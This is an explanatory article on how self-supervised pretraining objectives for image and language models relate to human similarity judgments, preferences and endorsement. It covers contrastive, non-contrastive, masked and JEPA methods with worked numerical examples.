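# Self-supervised pretraining objectives as stand-ins for human judgment

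## Self-supervised pretraining and the human judgments it replaces

Self-supervised pretraining is the first and usually the longest stage in training a modern AI model. In this stage the model learns from photographs, web pages, books and other material that nobody has labelled for training. A program turns this material into exercises, for instance by hiding a word and scoring the model's guess, so the right answer comes from the data itself. Supervised learning, the older method, gets its right answers from people, who look at each item and record a judgment. Researchers turned to self-supervision largely because collecting those judgments was so expensive. It is less clear whether a model trained without them ends up judging things as people would.

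### Labels from people and labels from the data

ImageNet is the best-known collection of human judgments about images. According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), the collection held 14,197,122 photographs sorted under 21,841 concepts in August 2014. Its makers gathered candidate pictures from Flickr and search engines, then had crowd workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk check them. For a yearly competition, they selected a subset with 1,000 categories and one label per photograph. A network trained on this subset assigns each photograph a probability for every category, and training raises the probability of the category the workers approved. If they approved "pier", training treats only "pier" as correct, even if the photograph also shows other things.

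Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, used the same photographs without the labels. Their method, SimCLR, makes two altered copies of every photograph in a batch, the group of images it processes together. Each copy is a random crop with its colours shifted and some blur added. In a batch of 8,192 photographs, each copy has one match, the other copy of the same photograph, and 16,382 non-matches. Training rewards the network for telling the match from the non-matches. The only label is which copies came from the same photograph, so nobody supplies a word such as "dog".

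With text, too, a developer can get human verdicts by paying someone to write a good answer to a question or to pick the better of two answers. To do without these verdicts, the developer can use an existing sentence, such as "She filled the kettle and made a pot of tea." A program shows the model every word before "tea", the model assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary, and training raises the probability of "tea". The other words in the sentence serve as exercises in the same way, so a single page yields hundreds of exercises. This method is called next-token prediction, where a token is a word or a piece of a word.

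### Representations, losses and objectives

Between input and output, a network turns each item into a list of numbers, which researchers call its *representation* of the item. In SimCLR's standard network, the list has 2,048 numbers. Each number means little by itself, but the distance between two lists shows how similar the model treats the two items as being.

A common measure of nearness is *cosine similarity*, which is the sum of the products of matching entries in two lists, divided by the product of the lists' lengths. Suppose a network represents each photograph with only two numbers, giving one dog (3, 4), another dog (4, 3) and a teapot (4, −3). Each list has length √(3² + 4²) = 5. The two dogs score (3×4 + 4×3) / (5×5) = 0.96, while the first dog and the teapot score (3×4 − 4×3) / 25 = 0. The scale runs from 1, for lists that point the same way, to −1, for lists that point in opposite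 directions. An experimenter can ask people how alike the same pairs are and compare their ratings with the network's scores.

A *loss* is a number that measures how far a model's output is from the target. Training adjusts the network's internal settings a little at a time to reduce the loss. In both examples above, the loss is high when the model gives a low probability to the right answer, which is the partner crop in one case and the next word in the other. SimCLR's loss is contrastive. Marjieh, Kumar and colleagues (2024) explain in *Learning Human-Aligned Representations with Contrastive Learning and Generative Similarity* that contrastive methods designate data points as "same" or "different", and training draws the same ones together and pushes the different ones apart.

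The *pretraining objective* is the loss together with the data on which it is calculated, including any alterations to the data. The definition includes the data because models trained with the same loss learn different things from different material. For example, *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, which has a standard modern design but was trained only on English text from 1700 to 1913, about 54 billion tokens in total. The team measured the probabilities it assigned to descriptions of 2,344 historical events. TypewriterLM assigned markedly lower probabilities to events after the cutoff than to earlier ones, while those from Llama-3.1-8B, a modern model, stayed flat across the centuries. Style also mattered. When the team took a test of choosing the sensible continuation of an everyday scene and rewrote the scenes in the manner of the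 1800s ("baking biscuits at the hearth"), TypewriterLM's accuracy rose from 36.2% to 40.0%, while that of Qwen3-4B, another modern model, fell from 66.2% to 54.0%.

Image models also depend on how their training data is chosen. *DINOv3* (2025) compares raw images with a set balanced by a clustering program, using the same training method for both. The choice made little difference on ImageNet categories, where a simple classifier on top of the representations scored 84.8 with the raw images and 85.4 with the balanced ones. But the score rose from 70.1 to 81.3 on identifying species, and from 63.3 to 85.2 on retrieving pictures of Paris landmarks. So people who choose and filter training data still exercise judgment, though over whole collections rather than individual items.

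A *base model* is a model at the end of pretraining, before any fine-tuning. A base language model "only continues text", in the words of *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes models trained on Polish writing from before 1918. It continues the opening of a letter with more of the letter, and it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, depending on what tends to follow such a question in its training text. *Post-training* is all the training after pretraining: fine-tuning on example answers, training on preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the training program uses a score to determine which of the model's attempts to reinforce.

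Pretraining takes up most of the time spent training a language model. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published the full training record of a family of language models. Base training of the larger one, with 32 billion parameters, took about 47 days and post-training about 9, although the team later ran reinforcement learning for another 21 days on a smaller set of machines. The two stages also overlap more than their definitions suggest. After pretraining the model on trillions of tokens of web pages, academic papers and code, the team trained it on a further 100 billion tokens that deliberately included instructions with answers and worked reasoning, and they count this as part of making the base model. A recent base model may therefore have had some practice at following instructions, which matters for any claim about what a model can learn from raw text alone.

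Researchers can separate the contributions of pretraining and post-training by comparing published checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at successive points in training. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares six base models from four developers with their finished versions. For three of the six, the developers had released a copy after each stage of post-training.

### From jigsaw puzzles to language models

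Early self-supervised training of image networks relied on invented tasks. In *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction*, Doersch, Gupta and Efros (2015) cut two neighbouring patches from a photograph and trained a network to predict which of eight positions the second patch had occupied relative to the first. They took the idea from language research, where models already learned about words by predicting the words around them. The answers had no use in themselves, but they hoped that a network could only do well at the task by recognising objects and their parts. The task also got round the problem that "without labels, it is not even clear what should be represented". On a standard test of finding objects in photographs, this pretraining raised their network's score from 39.8 to 46.3, while a network pretrained on ImageNet's human labels scored 54.2. They also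 found that the network could locate some patches without recognising anything, by using the faint colour fringes that lenses leave, which vary across a picture.

Noroozi and Favaro (2016), in *Unsupervised Learning of Visual Representations by Solving Jigsaw Puzzles*, cut each photograph into nine tiles and shuffled them. Nine tiles allow 362,880 orders, so they drew up a much shorter list and trained the network to identify which order the program had used. They too had to guard against shortcuts, so they left random gaps between tiles to keep the network from simply matching edges.

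By 2020 contrastive training had overtaken the puzzles. Chen and colleagues tested SimCLR by freezing the trained network and fitting a simple classifier to its representations using ImageNet's labels. The classifier named the right category for 76.5% of images, matching ResNet-50, a standard network trained on the labels from the start. But when they trained ResNet-50 itself with SimCLR, in a shorter run, it reached only 64.5%, compared with 75% to 77% when trained on labels. SimCLR trained the network without human labels, but the test still depended on them.

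Next-token prediction became the dominant pretraining task for language models, and developers applied it to growing amounts of text. OpenAI used it in 2019 to train GPT-2 on WebText, which *What Survives a Loop?* (2026) describes as a collection of 40 gigabytes and over 8 million documents. The Chinese company DeepSeek-AI reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that it trained its larger model on 33 trillion tokens. Developers also added post-training after this stage. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (Sencar, Beka and colleagues, 2026) describes two widely used kinds, one that trains the model on demonstrations of good answers and one that uses preferences between answers. DeepSeek-AI used a more elaborate process, in which it fine-tuned separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics and coding, improved each by reinforcement learning, and then trained a single model to match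 the specialists' outputs.

### Why anyone wants a stand-in

A *stand-in* is an objective that developers use in place of human judgments because they expect it to lead to results that people would also give or approve. One reason to use a stand-in is that human judgments can be expensive to collect. Suppose a researcher wants people to rate the similarity of every pair in a set of images. A set of 120 images has a manageable 7,140 pairs, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the set's size. Marjieh, van Rijn and colleagues (2022) point out in *Words Are All You Need?* that 50,000 images make about 1.25 billion pairs. At five seconds a judgment and ten dollars an hour (they paid 9 to 12), one opinion on each pair would cost roughly 17 million dollars, and they collected about five opinions per pair to average out disagreement. All of ImageNet would make about 100 trillion pairs.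 More efficient designs need fewer judgments, but in others the number can grow with the cube of the set's size.

A pretrained network avoids this problem. Once it has computed a representation for each image, calculating the similarity of any pair takes very little computation. Several research groups had proposed using such scores to approximate human ones, and Marjieh and colleagues tested this on 611 pretrained models for images, sound and video. They found a large gap between the models' similarity scores and people's.

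Judging text takes even longer when it requires expertise. Sencar and colleagues wanted a model to give answers consistent with Islamic ethical and legal traditions. Seven specialists, all with doctorates or working towards them, spent about a year producing 2,782 example answers and 5,386 preference pairs. That is very little data compared with the trillions of tokens in a pretraining run.

Careful people also disagree with one another. When the three senior scholars on that project compared answers from different models without knowing which model had written which, their agreement was 0.142, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Over the whole set, all three preferred the models trained on the new data to the one trained without it, so they disagreed about individual answers more than about the general direction. These were hard questions of value, but naming the objects in a photograph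 is difficult too. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) rechecked ImageNet's validation images, which researchers use to score models, and judged about 12% of the original labels wrong. A third of the images needed more than one label, and 3.8% contained nothing from any of the 1,000 categories.

Their own effort also had problems. They trained seven annotators and stayed in constant contact with them, but still had to rewrite the guidelines repeatedly as new questions came up, such as whether a toy gun counts as a gun. On a set of difficult images where OpenAI's GPT-4o disagreed with the annotators, the annotators conceded or adopted the model's answer about half the time. Human judgments are thus both expensive and imperfect as a standard, which makes a replacement more attractive but also harder to check.

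People chose pretraining tasks such as matching two crops of a photograph and predicting the next word because the data already contains the answers, so nobody has to label it. A model that does these tasks well does not necessarily judge as people do, so the connection has to be shown case by case. Which pretraining objectives produce representations that agree with people's judgments? How much does pretraining accomplish before any fine-tuning? What structure does it add that people would reject if they saw it?

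## What it means for an objective to stand in for human judgment

When a pretraining objective stands in for human judgments, its results can match those judgments in three ways. *Agreement* means the model's representation groups things as people do, placing two items close together when people find them alike. *Prediction* means the model assigns high probability to what people would say or choose. *Endorsement* means people would approve of the model's groupings or outputs if they examined them with relevant information.

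A model can predict people's answers, give answers they would endorse on reflection, or group problems as they do, and still fail at the other two. In one puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but the right answer is five. A language model that gives "ten cents" a high probability predicts people's answers well, but few people would endorse that answer after checking the sum. The model might also represent the puzzle as similar to questions about baseball, while people would group it with other arithmetic problems.

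Endorsement can hold by itself too. Going by looks, many people would group the deadly death cap with the edible paddy straw mushroom. A model that groups it with other poisonous species neither sorts mushrooms as these people do nor predicts how they would sort them, but they would prefer its grouping once they knew the death cap was deadly.

A network can agree with human judgments without predicting them well or being suitable for a given purpose. Suppose it represents a dolphin as closer to a shark than to a cow, as many people would at a glance. Anyone who wanted to know which animals are related would reject this grouping, since dolphins, like cows, are mammals. The network's distances may also give a poor estimate of how many people would call the cow the odd one out, which it would need to estimate well to predict their judgments.

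Records of real experiments contain many human mistakes. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) includes part of a session in which a participant pressed one key for real English words and another for invented ones. The participant correctly rejected "bunkpunk" but also rejected "seaplane", so a model that predicts this person well has to predict that error. Binz and colleagues distinguish this kind of similarity to human behaviour from compliance with human preferences and values. They found that post-training makes language models worse at predicting what participants do.

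### Odd-one-out choices

Much of the evidence on agreement comes from THINGS, a collection of photographs of 1,854 kinds of object with ordinary English names. Participants saw photographs of three different objects and clicked on the one least like the other two. The first release contained 1.46 million responses from 5,301 crowd workers. In *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations*, Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) point out that this task has an advantage over ratings because participants don't all have to interpret a scale the same way.

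The 1,854 objects make 1.06 billion possible triplets, and the first release sampled only 0.14% of them. *How the mind sees the world* explains that such a small sample is enough only if people's sense of similarity depends on fairly few properties. Hebart, Contier and colleagues (2023), in *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations*, enlarged the collection to 4.70 million responses and fitted a model with 66 properties, such as being related to animals. The model matched about 64% of the choices held back for testing.

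To test a network on the same task, a researcher computes its representation of each photograph and the cosine similarity of each pair. The photograph outside the most similar pair is the network's odd one out. *Odd-one-out accuracy* is the share of triplets on which the network's odd one out matches the person's, and random guessing would score 33%.

Suppose a network gives cat and dog a similarity of 0.7, cat and candelabra 0.1, and dog and candelabra 0.2. Cat and dog are the closest pair, so the network's odd one out is the candelabra, which nearly everyone would also pick.

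The same similarities can also produce probabilities, through a formula called the softmax. It raises the number *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each similarity and divides each result by the total:

- cat and dog: e^0.7 ≈ 2.01
- cat and candelabra: e^0.1 ≈ 1.11
- dog and candelabra: e^0.2 ≈ 1.22

The total is 4.34, so the probability that cat and dog are the closest pair is 2.01 / 4.34, or about 46%. This is a poor prediction because it implies that more than half of people would pick the cat or the dog as the odd one out. Cosine similarities run only from −1 to 1, which limits how high a probability the softmax can produce. Even a pair with similarity 1 would get only 79% if the other two pairs had similarity −1. Multiplying all three similarities by ten would raise the 46% to 99% without changing the network's choice. Odd-one-out accuracy depends only on which similarity is largest,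 so a network can get every choice right and still poorly predict how often people make each choice.

Muttenthaler and colleagues give knife, table and candelabra as an example of an ambiguous triplet. One person might choose the table as the odd one out because it is furniture, another the knife because candelabras stand on tables, and a third the candelabra because most meals involve a knife and a table. If 10 of 25 people chose the knife, 8 the table and 7 the candelabra, a network that must pick one item could match at most 10 of them, or 40%, by picking the knife. If the network's three similarities are nearly equal, the softmax gives each item a probability of about a third, which is a good prediction of how these 25 people split.

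### Why the ceiling is only 67%

The *noise ceiling* is the best score any model could reach, given that people disagree. For THINGS, the researchers collected 25 responses to each of 1,000 randomly chosen triplets, found the share of people who made the most popular choice on each triplet, and averaged these shares to get 67.22%. A network that scores 50% is therefore about halfway between guessing and the ceiling. Hebart and colleagues note that this method slightly overestimates the ceiling because it always counts whichever choice happened to win in the sample.

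A ceiling of 67% would result if everybody agreed on half of the triplets and split evenly three ways on the other half. Some disagreement about everyday objects is unsurprising, because the program drew them at random and few triplets contain a pair as obviously alike as cat and dog. Participants were also told to focus on the object but were given no rule for what makes an object the odd one out.

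*Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes* describes a later version of the task with three sets of instructions. One asked people to match items by appearance, another by concept (for instance, what an item is for), and the third by whether they would expect to find the items in the same place. Given a knife, a table and a candelabra, people could match a different pair under each set of instructions.

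Human judgments of similarity also depend on context. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of images of a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. The cart can be grouped with the canoe, because both are vehicles, or with the dog, because both images contain an animal. When people saw these images alongside a photograph of a deer, they picked the canoe as the odd one out, while a model that ignored the deer picked the dog. Letting similarities change with context raised odd-one-out accuracy by up to 15%.

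Carelessness seems to explain less of the disagreement than differences between people do. When Hebart and colleagues showed some participants the same triplet twice, their choices were about 86% consistent, compared with about 68% between different people. The repeat came after only 16 to 20 other triplets, so memory may have raised the first figure. Still, much of the disagreement counted as noise in the ceiling probably comes from lasting differences between people, and a network with one fixed set of distances cannot match everyone's choices.

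### Comparing whole patterns of similarity

Odd-one-out accuracy measures only whether the closest pair in each triplet matches. To compare the full pattern of similarities, researchers use representational similarity analysis. *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) introduced the method to connect brain measurements, behaviour and computational models, which have no obvious unit-by-unit correspondence. The method compares the distances between items within each system, so researchers don't have to match each of a network's 2,048 numbers to a part of the brain.

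*A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) describes how to compare a network's representations with human judgments. The researcher makes a table with a row and a column for every item and enters in each cell how different the network's representations of the two items are. A second table holds people's judgments of how different the items are. The researcher then ranks the pairs in each table by difference and calculates how well the rankings match. Nili and colleagues prefer ranks to the raw differences because a model may order the pairs as people do even if its differences do not rise in proportion to theirs.

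In the example above, the network ranks cat and dog as most alike, then dog and candelabra, then cat and candelabra. Suppose people also put cat and dog first but swap the other two pairs. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones, is then only 0.5, even though the network and people both choose the candelabra as the odd one out.

Real comparisons use many more pairs. Muttenthaler and colleagues took one set of judgments from an experiment in which 20 people arranged 118 photographs on a screen, placing similar ones near each other. This gives 6,903 pairs. The choice of correlation can also affect the result. Nili and colleagues warn that Spearman's correlation can favour a crude model that only sorts items into categories over a more accurate one, and recommend Kendall's tau-a for such cases.

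These correlations also have a ceiling. In their test of 611 pretrained models, Marjieh and colleagues estimated it by splitting the human raters in half and checking how well the two halves' ratings matched.

### The likelihood of recorded answers

Researchers usually measure prediction by the *log-likelihood* of answers that people have already given. The model reads what the participant read, and the researcher records the probability the model gave to the participant's answer. The score is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, averaged over all answers and measured in nats, and a lower score is better. A probability of 1 scores 0, a probability of one third scores 1.10, and the 46% in the worked triplet scores 0.77 for each person who chose the candelabra. If an answer is several tokens long, the researcher adds up the tokens' scores, as *Centaur* (2024) explains.

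This measure rewards a model for predicting people's mistakes. Suppose 70 people in 100 answer "ten cents" to the bat-and-ball puzzle and 30 give the correct answer, "five cents". A model that assigns these answers probabilities of 70% and 30% has an average loss of 0.61 nats, the lowest possible on this data. A model that assigns 99% to the correct answer and 1% to the wrong one has an average loss of 3.23 nats, although most people would prefer its help with their accounts.

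*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) tested language models on Psych-101, a collection of 10.7 million choices from 160 psychology experiments. A small base model with 0.6 billion parameters had an average loss of 0.731 nats, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 48% for the choice a participant made. After fine-tuning on other participants' choices, its average loss fell to 0.528 nats, or about 59%.

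A model can score well without reaching its predictions the way people reach their choices. If a participant keeps pressing the same key, for example, a model can do well by predicting that key again without using the question. Oh and Gobet checked for this by replacing the details of the stimuli and feedback with generic placeholders but keeping the participants' earlier choices. Their fine-tuned models lost 75.7% of the information they had learned and did worse than chance, so they had not relied on past choices alone.

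### Blind comparisons

Endorsement is harder to measure, because it depends on what people would think after careful consideration. The closest common measure is the blind preference comparison. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a public website of the same name, where a visitor types a request and receives answers from two unnamed models. The site shows the models' names only after the visitor votes, so a model's reputation cannot sway the vote. The paper reports that the site had collected over 240,000 votes, and that these agreed well with the verdicts of expert raters.

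A preference is weaker than approval, since the better of two answers may still be bad. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains that the site therefore has four buttons: one for each model, one for a tie and one for "both are bad". Only the last clearly records disapproval. Even that judgment may change over time, because the voting public keeps changing and, as the title suggests, may come to expect more.

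The quality of the votes also varies. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) uses a public set of 55,000 votes to examine how arbitrary votes can shift a model's ranking. It notes that the site's filters do more to catch bots than to tell careful voters from careless ones. Even a careful voter may not run the code in an answer or look up its references. Hiding the models' names removes one source of bias, but it does not give voters the information they need to endorse an answer.

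*Quantifying Learnability and Describability of Visual Concepts Emerging in Representation Learning* (2020) tests whether people can learn to recognise groups of images that networks found mostly in unlabelled photographs. This is a useful first step because it shows whether a grouping makes sense to people, but they may still reject it. For example, anyone could learn to recognise a group of photographs with a watermark in the corner, but few would want a medical scanner to rely on the watermark.

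### When people's groupings are there but the distances hide them

Sometimes the distances between a network's representations don't match human similarity judgments, even though the representations contain the information needed to match them. Suppose a network represents each photograph with two numbers. The first is positive for animals and negative for objects, and the second is positive for indoor scenes and negative for outdoor ones. A cat indoors is (1, 3), a dog outdoors (1, −3) and a candelabra indoors (−1, 3). The cosine similarity is −0.8 for cat and dog and 0.8 for cat and candelabra, so the dog is the odd one out by this measure.

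If we now multiply the first number by 3 and divide the second by 3, the cat becomes (3, 1), the dog (3, −1) and the candelabra (−3, 1). Multiplying matching entries and adding the products gives 8 for cat and dog, −8 for cat and candelabra, and −10 for dog and candelabra. The odd one out is now the candelabra.

A *linear probe* finds such an adjustment automatically. Muttenthaler and colleagues left each network unchanged and fitted a matrix, a table of multipliers that stretches, shrinks and mixes the numbers in the network's representations. They chose the matrix that gave the highest softmax probability to people's recorded choices, with a penalty on large entries. When they tested it on objects it had not been fitted to, agreement improved substantially, and the best networks reached between 60% and 61.5%.

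Has pretraining then taught these networks human judgment, or has the probe supplied it from human data?

There is a good case for crediting pretraining, because a linear probe can only rearrange information that the network has already extracted. In the example, the network could tell animals from objects before anyone used human judgments. The probes that Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted to THINGS also improved agreement with human judgments on two other sets of photographs, where different people had done a different task. The probes recovered food and animals well but sports equipment and royal objects poorly, so the result depended on what each network had learned.

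The case for crediting the human data is that the representation doesn't indicate which adjustment is right. Someone who wanted to sort photographs by setting could fit a probe to the same network and get the opposite grouping. People's answers determined that animals should count for more than rooms. The probe's matrix also has about 4.2 million adjustable entries for a representation of 2,048 numbers, which is more than the number of responses in the first release of THINGS.

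A network that needs a probe has learned distinctions from which people's judgments are easy to build, but it has not learned to judge similarity as people do, because agreement is defined by the network's unmodified distances. Such a network is still valuable because the human data costs little. At the rate Hebart and colleagues paid, ten cents for 20 choices, 1.46 million choices cost about $7,300, while a single answer to every possible triplet would cost about $5.3 million. Pretraining plus a probe can therefore replace most but not all of the human judgments.

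Fine-tuning a language model on human choices raises the same question, but the human data generalizes less well in this case. All 14 of Oh and Gobet's fine-tuned models predicted new participants in familiar experiments better than the best base model they tested, which had 14 billion parameters. Only three outperformed that base model on experiments outside the training collection.

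## What image pretraining objectives reward

The distances between a network's representations are a by-product of training, and the loss can leave many of them undetermined. SimCLR trains a network to match two altered copies of the same photograph, which many different representations would allow. We can find out what an objective rewards by imagining a network that does its task perfectly. Its representations must keep enough information about each photograph to match the copies, but they could lose the rest.

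A network trained to match two copies of a photograph could match every pair exactly by giving every photograph the same list of numbers, but that solution would be useless. Researchers call this *collapse*. Aubret, Triesch and Teulière (2026) write in *Your Self-Supervised Projection Head Captures Object Co-Occurrence Statistics* that methods of this kind differ mainly in how they prevent it.

### The contrastive loss

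SimCLR prevents collapse by comparing each copy with non-matches as well as with its match. Its loss is a version of InfoNCE, which van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018) introduced in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* for tasks such as picking out what comes next in a recording of speech. Call one copy of a photograph the anchor. Let s⁺ be its cosine similarity to its match, the *positive*, and let s₁, s₂ and so on be its similarities to the non-matches, the *negatives*. The loss for this anchor is

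loss = −ln [ e^(s⁺/τ) / (e^(s⁺/τ) + e^(s₁/τ) + e^(s₂/τ) + …) ]

This is the softmax from the odd-one-out example, except that the formula first divides each similarity by the temperature τ, a number the researcher sets. The fraction in brackets is the probability the network assigns to the true match.

Suppose the anchor and its match are two crops of a dog photograph, with a similarity of 0.8. There are two negatives, a teapot at 0.2 and another photograph at 0.5. With a temperature of 0.1, the terms are:

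- match: e^8 ≈ 2,981
- photograph at 0.5: e^5 ≈ 148
- teapot at 0.2: e^2 ≈ 7

The match gets 2,981 / 3,137, or about 95% of the total, so the loss is about 0.05. With a temperature of 0.5, the same representations give terms of 4.95, 2.72 and 1.49, so the match gets only 54% and the loss is about 0.62.

If the photograph at 0.5 shows a different dog, most people would want the two dogs close together, but the formula treats the second dog like any other negative. At a temperature of 0.1, lowering its similarity to 0.2, the same as the teapot's, would cut the loss from 0.05 to 0.005, and raising it to 0.7 would increase the loss to 0.32. Training therefore pushes the dogs apart, and it pushes hardest on the negatives most similar to the anchor. The push on the second dog is about 20 times as strong as the push on the teapot at a temperature of 0.1, but less than twice as strong at a temperature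 of 0.5.

This happens all the time in real training. ImageNet's competition set has 1,000 categories, so in a batch of 8,192 photographs each copy has about 16 negatives from its own category. In *Debiased Contrastive Learning*, Chuang, Robinson and colleagues (2020) used labels to draw negatives only from other categories. The representations became better for classification, but using labels meant the method was no longer self-supervised. They then estimated how much of the repulsion came from same-category photographs and subtracted it. This raised SimCLR's accuracy by 4.26% on STL-10, where same-category negatives are common because the collection has only ten categories. The correction depends on the chance that two random photographs share a category, which amounts to an assumption about how finely people would sort them.

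Cosine similarity ignores the magnitude of a representation, so each representation can be pictured as a point on a sphere. In *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, Wang and Isola (2020) proved that the loss splits into two parts when the number of negatives is very large. One part is lowest when both copies of every photograph land on the same point, and the other is lowest when the points for different photographs spread evenly over the sphere. A network that minimizes both must keep whatever still identifies a photograph after the alterations, and it may discard anything the alterations change.

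Spreading photographs evenly over the sphere does not determine which ones are neighbours. The loss would be equally low whether the dogs shared one region or were scattered among the teapots, so any resemblance to human categories must have another source. Aubret and colleagues describe a theory that attributes it to overlap between the altered copies of different photographs. A tight crop of one dog's fur can look much like a tight crop of another's, so the network gives the two crops similar representations, and each crop is tied to the rest of its own photograph. Other researchers say the network's design also matters.

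A network can improve at the matching task and still learn a worse representation. When Chen and colleagues removed the step that scales vectors to the same length before comparing them, the network found the right match 92% of the time, up from 88% with their best setting. But the accuracy of a classifier trained on its representations fell from 64% to 57%.

Van den Oord and colleagues showed that when the loss is as low as possible, each score is proportional to how probable an item is as the anchor's partner, divided by how probable it is in general. Contrastive training thus defines two images as similar if they are likely to be views of the same photograph. This often matches what people mean by similar, but the loss doesn't require it to.

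### Objectives without negatives

BYOL, a method from 2020, uses only matching pairs. It keeps two versions of a network. The first receives one copy of a photograph and, with a small extra network called a predictor, predicts the second version's representation of the other copy. Training adjusts the first version and the predictor to improve these predictions, and updates the second version by slowly averaging in the first one's settings.

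Both networks could still give every photograph the same list, and the loss would be zero. The training procedure, not the loss, steers them away from this solution. In *LeJEPA*, Balestriero and LeCun (2025) criticise such safeguards as under-specified and hard to tune. They report that without the predictor and the second network, methods of this type collapse and perform at chance.

Barlow Twins (2021) and VICReg (2022) build the safeguard into the loss. VICReg rewards similar lists of numbers for the two copies of a photograph, but it also requires each number to vary across the batch, so the network can't give every photograph the same list. A further penalty applies when two of the numbers rise and fall together, which keeps the network from repeating one piece of information throughout the list. Barlow Twins gets a similar effect by requiring each number in one copy's list to correlate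 with the same number in the other copy's list and not with the rest.

These methods do not treat any particular pair of photographs as different. Two photographs of dogs can have similar representations as long as the batch as a whole stays spread out, which removes the direct conflict in the worked example. A perfect solution still has to ignore the alterations and does not have to group the dogs. Balestriero and LeCun also warn that controlling only averages and correlations allows degenerate solutions, which researchers had already observed in VICReg.

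DINO (2021) uses self-distillation, training a *student* network to match a *teacher* whose settings are again a slow average of the student's. The teacher sees large crops and assigns each one probabilities over a long list of unnamed categories that nobody defined in advance. The student sees both large and small crops and must produce the same probabilities. To do this perfectly, it must keep whatever a small piece of a scene reveals about the whole, and it can drop details that differ from crop to crop. Two adjustments to the teacher's output prevent collapse. One stops a single category from dominating for every photograph, and the other stops all categories from becoming equally likely.

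DINOv2 added a second objective, in which the student has to match the teacher's output for parts of the picture hidden from it. During long training of DINOv3, the representations of individual patches, the small squares into which the network divides a picture, got worse. Its developers responded with *Gram anchoring*, which keeps the similarity between every pair of patches in a picture close to what it was at an earlier stage of training. The individual representations may change as long as these similarities stay close to the earlier ones. *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that this does not require a patch's representation to be consistent from one view to another, or its colours and other pixel-level properties to remain recoverable.

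### Predicting what is hidden

Masked reconstruction doesn't need matching pairs. In the best-known version, the masked autoencoder (MAE), a program hides most of a photograph's patches and the network fills in the missing pixels from the rest. Collapse is not a danger because the network could not rebuild different photographs from the same list of numbers. A perfect solution must keep everything that helps to predict pixels, including lighting, texture and exact position. It therefore discards much less than SimCLR's would, but it is also less likely to give photographs of two dogs similar lists of numbers.

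The loss is usually the squared difference between predicted and true pixels, so a lawn that fills half the picture counts for far more than the dog's eyes. Squared error also rewards guessing an average when the answer is uncertain. Suppose a hidden patch is equally likely to be black (0) or white (1). Guessing either colour gives an average error of 0.5, while guessing grey (0.5) gives only 0.25. Grey scores best even though it is certainly wrong, whereas a person filling in the picture would pick black or white. In 2018, van den Oord and colleagues argued against modelling every detail this way, noting that an image may contain thousands of bits of information, while naming one of 1,024 categories takes only 10.

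Joint-embedding predictive architectures, or JEPAs, predict the representation of the hidden part of an image instead of its pixels. The representation of a lawn can leave out the position of each blade of grass, so the network doesn't have to predict it. But collapse becomes a risk again, because a network can make its representations easy to predict by making them all the same. I-JEPA, a 2023 version for images, uses a teacher network and a student network to guard against this.

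LeJEPA replaces the teacher with a rule that the representations, taken together, should spread equally in every direction and follow a bell curve along each. The program picks random directions and penalizes any mismatch between the spread of the representations along each one and a bell curve. A collapsed network would fail this check because it puts every photograph at one point. The loss is a weighted sum of this penalty and the distance between the representations of different views of the same photograph, with a recommended weight of 0.05 on the penalty. A large network trained this way reached 79% accuracy on ImageNet with a linear classifier.

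Balestriero and LeCun argue for the round cloud because, when nobody knows what the representations will be used for, equal spread in all directions gives the lowest worst-case error. Das and Chaudhari (2026) dispute this in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, where "isotropic" means equally spread in all directions. They point out that natural tasks have structure, so the worst case is a poor guide. They also show that the check is easy to pass. With batches of 256 and lists of 64 numbers, 90% of the batches they had built to use only 32 of the 64 dimensions passed. In their trained LeJEPA network, the lists for ambiguous photographs were smaller in magnitude than those for clear ones, which the round cloud does not allow. Their own rule allows this difference, and it matched the accuracy of LeJEPA and its variants in 4.7 times fewer passes through ImageNet.

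Das and Chaudhari's objection matters for agreement with people because a representation designed for every possible task will not necessarily favour the distinctions people care about. Bringing out those distinctions may require a probe fitted to human choices.

### Who decides what does not matter

Nobody labels the photographs in any of the methods above, but human judgment still shapes what the network learns. When researchers add colour shifts to the augmentations, they train the network to treat a red car and a yellow car as the same thing. Unlike a labeller, the person who chooses the augmentations makes a few decisions that apply to every photograph, without looking at any of them.

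In *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2020) measured the effect of one such decision, adding rotation to the augmentations. They trained a contrastive network on 100 ImageNet categories with and without rotation, then tested whether a linear classifier could use its representations to identify which of four orientations a photograph was in. The classifier's accuracy fell from 61.1% without rotation to 43.3% with it, compared with 25% for guessing. Accuracy on the object categories also fell, from 81.0% to 79.4%.

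No single setting suits every use. Xiao and colleagues note that a flower looks much the same after a rotation but a car does not, and that colour matters more for telling bird species apart than for telling a bird from a dog. They trained several outputs on top of a shared network, each allowed to stay sensitive to one kind of alteration. Treating colour and rotation this way raised accuracy on a collection of 1,010 species from 36.2% to 44.0%. The choice of which alterations to ignore can then wait until someone has a task in mind, although a person still has to list the alterations.

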